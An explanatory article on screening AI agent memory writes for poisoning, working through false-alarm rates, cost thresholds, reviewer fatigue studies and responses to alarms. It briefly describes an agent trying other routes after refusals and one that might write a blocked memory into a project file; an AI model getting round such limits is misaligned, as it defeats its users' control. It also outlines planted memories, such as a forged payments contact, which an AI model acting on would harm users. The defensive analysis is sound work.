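Whether a detector is worth running depends on how rare attacks are, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and what the system does with a flagged write. A hypothetical agent service handles 10,000 memory writes a day, one of them poisoned. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 0.4% of legitimate writes, the same false-positive rate as the write-time screen in Bhowmik's test.

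### Forty false alarms a day

This detector raises about 40 false alarms a day (0.4% of 9,999) and 0.9 real ones, so its precision is about 2%. In a 30-day month, a reviewer would read about 1,230 alarms, of which 27 would be real. The detector would miss three other attacks.

If the reviewer always decides correctly, catching one attack takes about 45 reviews (40.9 / 0.9). Screening is therefore worthwhile when the harm prevented per caught attack exceeds the cost of about 45 reviews, ignoring the cost of running the detector. At three minutes per review, that is about two and a quarter hours of work. A forged supplier address could easily cost a company more than that, but an unwanted preference for French would not.

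Detecting every attack would reduce the 45 reviews only to 41, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.04% would reduce them to about five, as would a tenfold increase in attacks. Nobody has a good figure for the base rate of attacks, so the number of reviews at a real service could be much higher or lower than 45.

Security researchers had this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because there are so many more healthy people that false positives far outnumber true ones. The fallacy is to judge the result by the test's accuracy and ignore how rare the disease is.

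Axelsson then considers a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. It produces a million log records a day, or 100,000 events of ten records each, and two of those events are intrusions. Even if the detector catches both, a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of alarms are real. For two thirds of them to be real, the false-positive rate has to be about one in 100,000.

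Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms people will tolerate in intrusion detection, and turned to research on operators of power stations, steel mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators would have completely lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. To keep false alarms down to even half of the total, the detector in the memory service would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000.

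A second piece of evidence can help more than a better detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. In the memory service, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 225 (90% / 0.4%), which raises the probability from 0.01% to 2.2%. A second, independent alarm with the same error rates would raise it to about 84%. Acting only on double alarms would cut false alarms to about one a week but lower the detection rate to 81%.

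Finding an independent second source is difficult. Two filters that read the same text will probably make some of the same mistakes, and repeating one filter may add nothing. Bhowmik's screen, for example, blocked the same three turns in every run. A provenance record or a supplier register would be a better second source.

### How many harmless writes a test needs

The calculation depends on the false-positive rate. The table shows how many independent harmless writes a test needs before the 95% upper limit on that rate falls to the claimed value.

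| Claimed false-positive rate | Writes needed, no alarms | Writes needed, one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.4% | 750 | 1,190 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| 0.009% | 33,300 | 52,700 |

A test needs only 29 attacks, all detected, to support a detection rate of 90%. A test meant to show both 90% detection and 0.1% false positives therefore needs about a hundred times as many harmless writes as attacks. Agent Memory Guard's benchmark has the opposite balance, with 40 attacks and 15 harmless samples.

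A service can easily collect harmless writes by running the detector for a day without acting on its alarms. If one write in 10,000 is poisoned, nearly every alarm will be false, and one person can read all 40 in an afternoon. Forty alarms would put the true false-alarm rate between about 0.3% and 0.5%.

### When to act on an alarm

Let p be the probability that a write is poisoned. C_FP is the cost of acting against a legitimate write, and C_FN is the cost of letting a poisoned one through. Acting costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, while doing nothing costs p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

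p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This assumes that acting prevents all of the harm and that correct decisions cost nothing.

For a language preference, such as the request for French in (a), blocking a genuine one might cost the user £1 worth of time and annoyance. Storing a planted one might cost about the same, because the user will notice the wrong language and correct it. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. For a payments contact, such as (d), blocking a genuine one might cost £200 in late payments and chasing, and storing a false one might cost £20,000. The threshold is then 200 / 20,200, or about 1%.

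These sums are invented, but they show why one policy for every alarm makes little sense. At a 2.2% probability of poisoning, the system should block the payments contact but store the language preference. In practice, the probability would also differ, since attackers are probably more interested in payments than in languages. A service should therefore estimate it separately for each kind of write.

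The threshold also depends on the response. If calling the supplier costs £5 and replaces blocking the contact, checking is worthwhile when the probability that the memory was planted is above about 0.025% (5 / 20,000).

A detector is useful only if its result can change the decision. In the memory service, a write that raises no alarm still has about a 0.001% chance of being poisoned. If a mistaken payment could cost more than about £500,000, the £5 call is worth making whether or not there was an alarm. An alarm from this detector should never stop a language preference from being saved, so there is no reason to screen language preferences.

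### Refused preferences and corrections

When a filter removes a user's preference, the user has to state it again and may not realise why it was lost. They may conclude that the agent is forgetful and stop telling it things.

Blocking a correction can do more damage than blocking a new fact. If the filter blocks "the office has moved to Leeds", the agent will send visitors to the old address in York without checking, whereas an agent with no address would have to ask for one. The damage grows with every session that uses the old fact, but the reviewer who rejected the update sees only one closed alarm.

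In the extreme case, the agent stops learning, as it would under Wang and colleagues' approval instruction if the owner never replied.

The 40 false alarms could affect 40 different users once each, or they could mostly affect a few users whose work resembles an attack, such as a security researcher who saves examples of prompt injections. The average is 0.4% either way, so a service should count false alarms per user as well as per write.

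### People who approve without reading

The figure of 45 reviews assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get many requests tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts are probably for routine commands. In the memory service, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of flagged writes, so someone who approved every write without reading it would be right 98% of the time.

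Anthropic ran an experiment that could distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six that auto mode let through, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The share of testers who caught the command also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

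Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than in their own projects, and the article gives no false-positive rate for the classifier. Still, 13.6% is so low that people would have to behave very differently in a more realistic setting for human review to be reliable.

If reviewers of flagged memories did equally badly, catching one attack would take about 330 reviews instead of 45. At the 5% rate, it would take about 900. A memory entry is usually easier to read than a shell command, so these figures may be too pessimistic.

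Other evidence also suggests that people use approval settings mainly to get rid of prompts:

- In a survey of 16 agent users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read consent prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them.
- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect of the action clear.
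- *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, and not growing trust. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore learn the wrong lesson.

Prompting users less often does not necessarily improve their decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group that decided on each action separately.

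Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision for later. Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan compared complete designs, so the study can't show which feature made the difference. The agent's overreach also wasn't an outside attack, and some participants may have been happy with an action they hadn't asked for.

### What assistants tell users about memory changes

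An agent can interrupt the user less by notifying them that it has saved something instead of asking permission first. A false alarm then takes the user just a glance, but the notice helps only if they look at it.

According to Microsoft, Copilot asks before it saves information that seems important, and it shows "Memory updated" after saving something the user told it to remember. Microsoft calls this signal "subtle" in a blog post. Claude Code displays messages such as "Saved 2 memories", and Anthropic says users can open, edit or delete the saved files. Claude Code also asks for approval the first time a project's instruction file imports text from outside the project's folder.

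Other assistants save more in the background. Since August 2026, Claude has added topics to memory during a conversation without being asked, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* promises a notice of each save only for sensitive topics, such as health, and only if the user has allowed Claude to remember such topics. Under this policy, a planted payments contact could enter memory without a notice.

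ChatGPT tells users when it saves or updates a memory, according to an OpenAI FAQ. Its newer memory system keeps a running summary instead. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes how users can review and correct that summary but doesn't mention notifying them when it changes.

The user may get another chance to spot a planted memory when a reply uses it. ChatGPT can list sources under a reply, including saved memories and connected emails, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. Gemini usually labels replies that use a memory "Your saved info", but Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label is sometimes wrong.

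ChatGPT's list is useful against poisoning because the user can use it to trace a claim back to the email it came from. A message such as "Saved 2 memories" doesn't show whether the user's request or a web page caused the write.

### Six responses to an alarm

The system's response largely determines what a false alarm costs.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Effect on a real attack |
|---|---|---|
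| Block the write | the whole update | stops it |
| Quarantine the entry | a delay, or the whole update if nobody reviews it | stops it unless a reviewer releases it |
| Ask the user | an interruption, and less attention to later questions | stops it if the user reads the question and knows the answer |
| Store it as untrusted | lower ranking or extra caution when the agent uses it | may only weaken it |
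| Limit what it can trigger | a confirmation when an important action depends on it | prevents those actions, but not bad advice |
| Roll back later | nothing at first, possibly other updates later | limits further harm |

Blocking a memory is the most harmful response to a false alarm, especially if the user doesn't find out. Claude never saves financial account numbers to memory, even on request, and Anthropic says that Claude tells the user when it refuses for this reason. Such a ban can be applied without estimating whether a particular number is genuine. It would keep a supplier's bank account number out of memory, but it might not cover (d) if the contact is a name and an email address.

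A system can also limit repeated false alarms. Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A memory filter could do the same when it keeps blocking a user's legitimate notes. But the agent must not treat a block as a problem to work around. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* described an agent that tried another approach after several refusals, which left the user unsure whether it still respected the limit they tried to set. Similarly, an agent that can't save a memory might write the text into an ordinary project file instead.

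If flagged memories are quarantined, a false alarm delays a legitimate memory rather than losing it, provided somebody reviews the entries. If the memory service's reviewer can handle only 30 of the 41 daily alarms, about 330 entries will be waiting after a month. The reviewer should check corrections first, because the agent keeps using the old fact while the new one is in quarantine.

Asking the user can separate (a) from (b) and (e) from (f), because the user knows what they requested. In (d), the user may not know the right contact either, so the question should prompt them to call the supplier to check, using a phone number from somewhere other than the document that gave the contact.

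Every question takes some of the user's attention, so the system should ask only when the answer matters. If an interruption costs 20p and a planted language preference costs £1, asking is worthwhile only if the probability of poisoning is above 20%, far more than the 2.2% probability after an alarm. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. For memory, the prompt could also show the exact entry, its source and the fact it would replace.

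Storing the entry with an untrusted label keeps the information available, but how useful it remains depends on how the agent treats the label. A heavy penalty at retrieval can have the same effect as blocking the entry, as in Karunanidhi's worst case, where almost every answer was lost. A gentler option is to add a warning to the model's context, as Claude Code does when its screening suspects an injection in a web page or file. An agent could then use a flagged pnpm note more carefully, but it might also ignore the warning on a planted note.

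Limiting what a memory can trigger postpones the check until the agent is about to take a risky action. The agent could use a flagged contact to answer a question, but would need fresh confirmation before sending money or confidential files to that contact. If one in 20 falsely flagged memories ever led to such an action, 40 false alarms would cause two confirmations instead of 40. The rule can also cover memories that raised no alarm, which protects against planted memories the detector misses. It does little about (b), because recommending a website too often doesn't require confirmation.

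Rolling back requires no work until somebody finds a problem, so it is a reasonable response to weak alarms about low-risk entries. It can remove the website's request for trust in (b) after a few biased answers, but it can't recover a payment to the false contact in (d). The system needs a record of each write to undo only the bad ones instead of restoring a whole earlier state. Claude Code records when it wrote a memory, and OpenAI offers a version history for saved memories on some plans. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, the audit log doesn't include individual members' memory edits, so an administrator couldn't use it to find when a false entry appeared.
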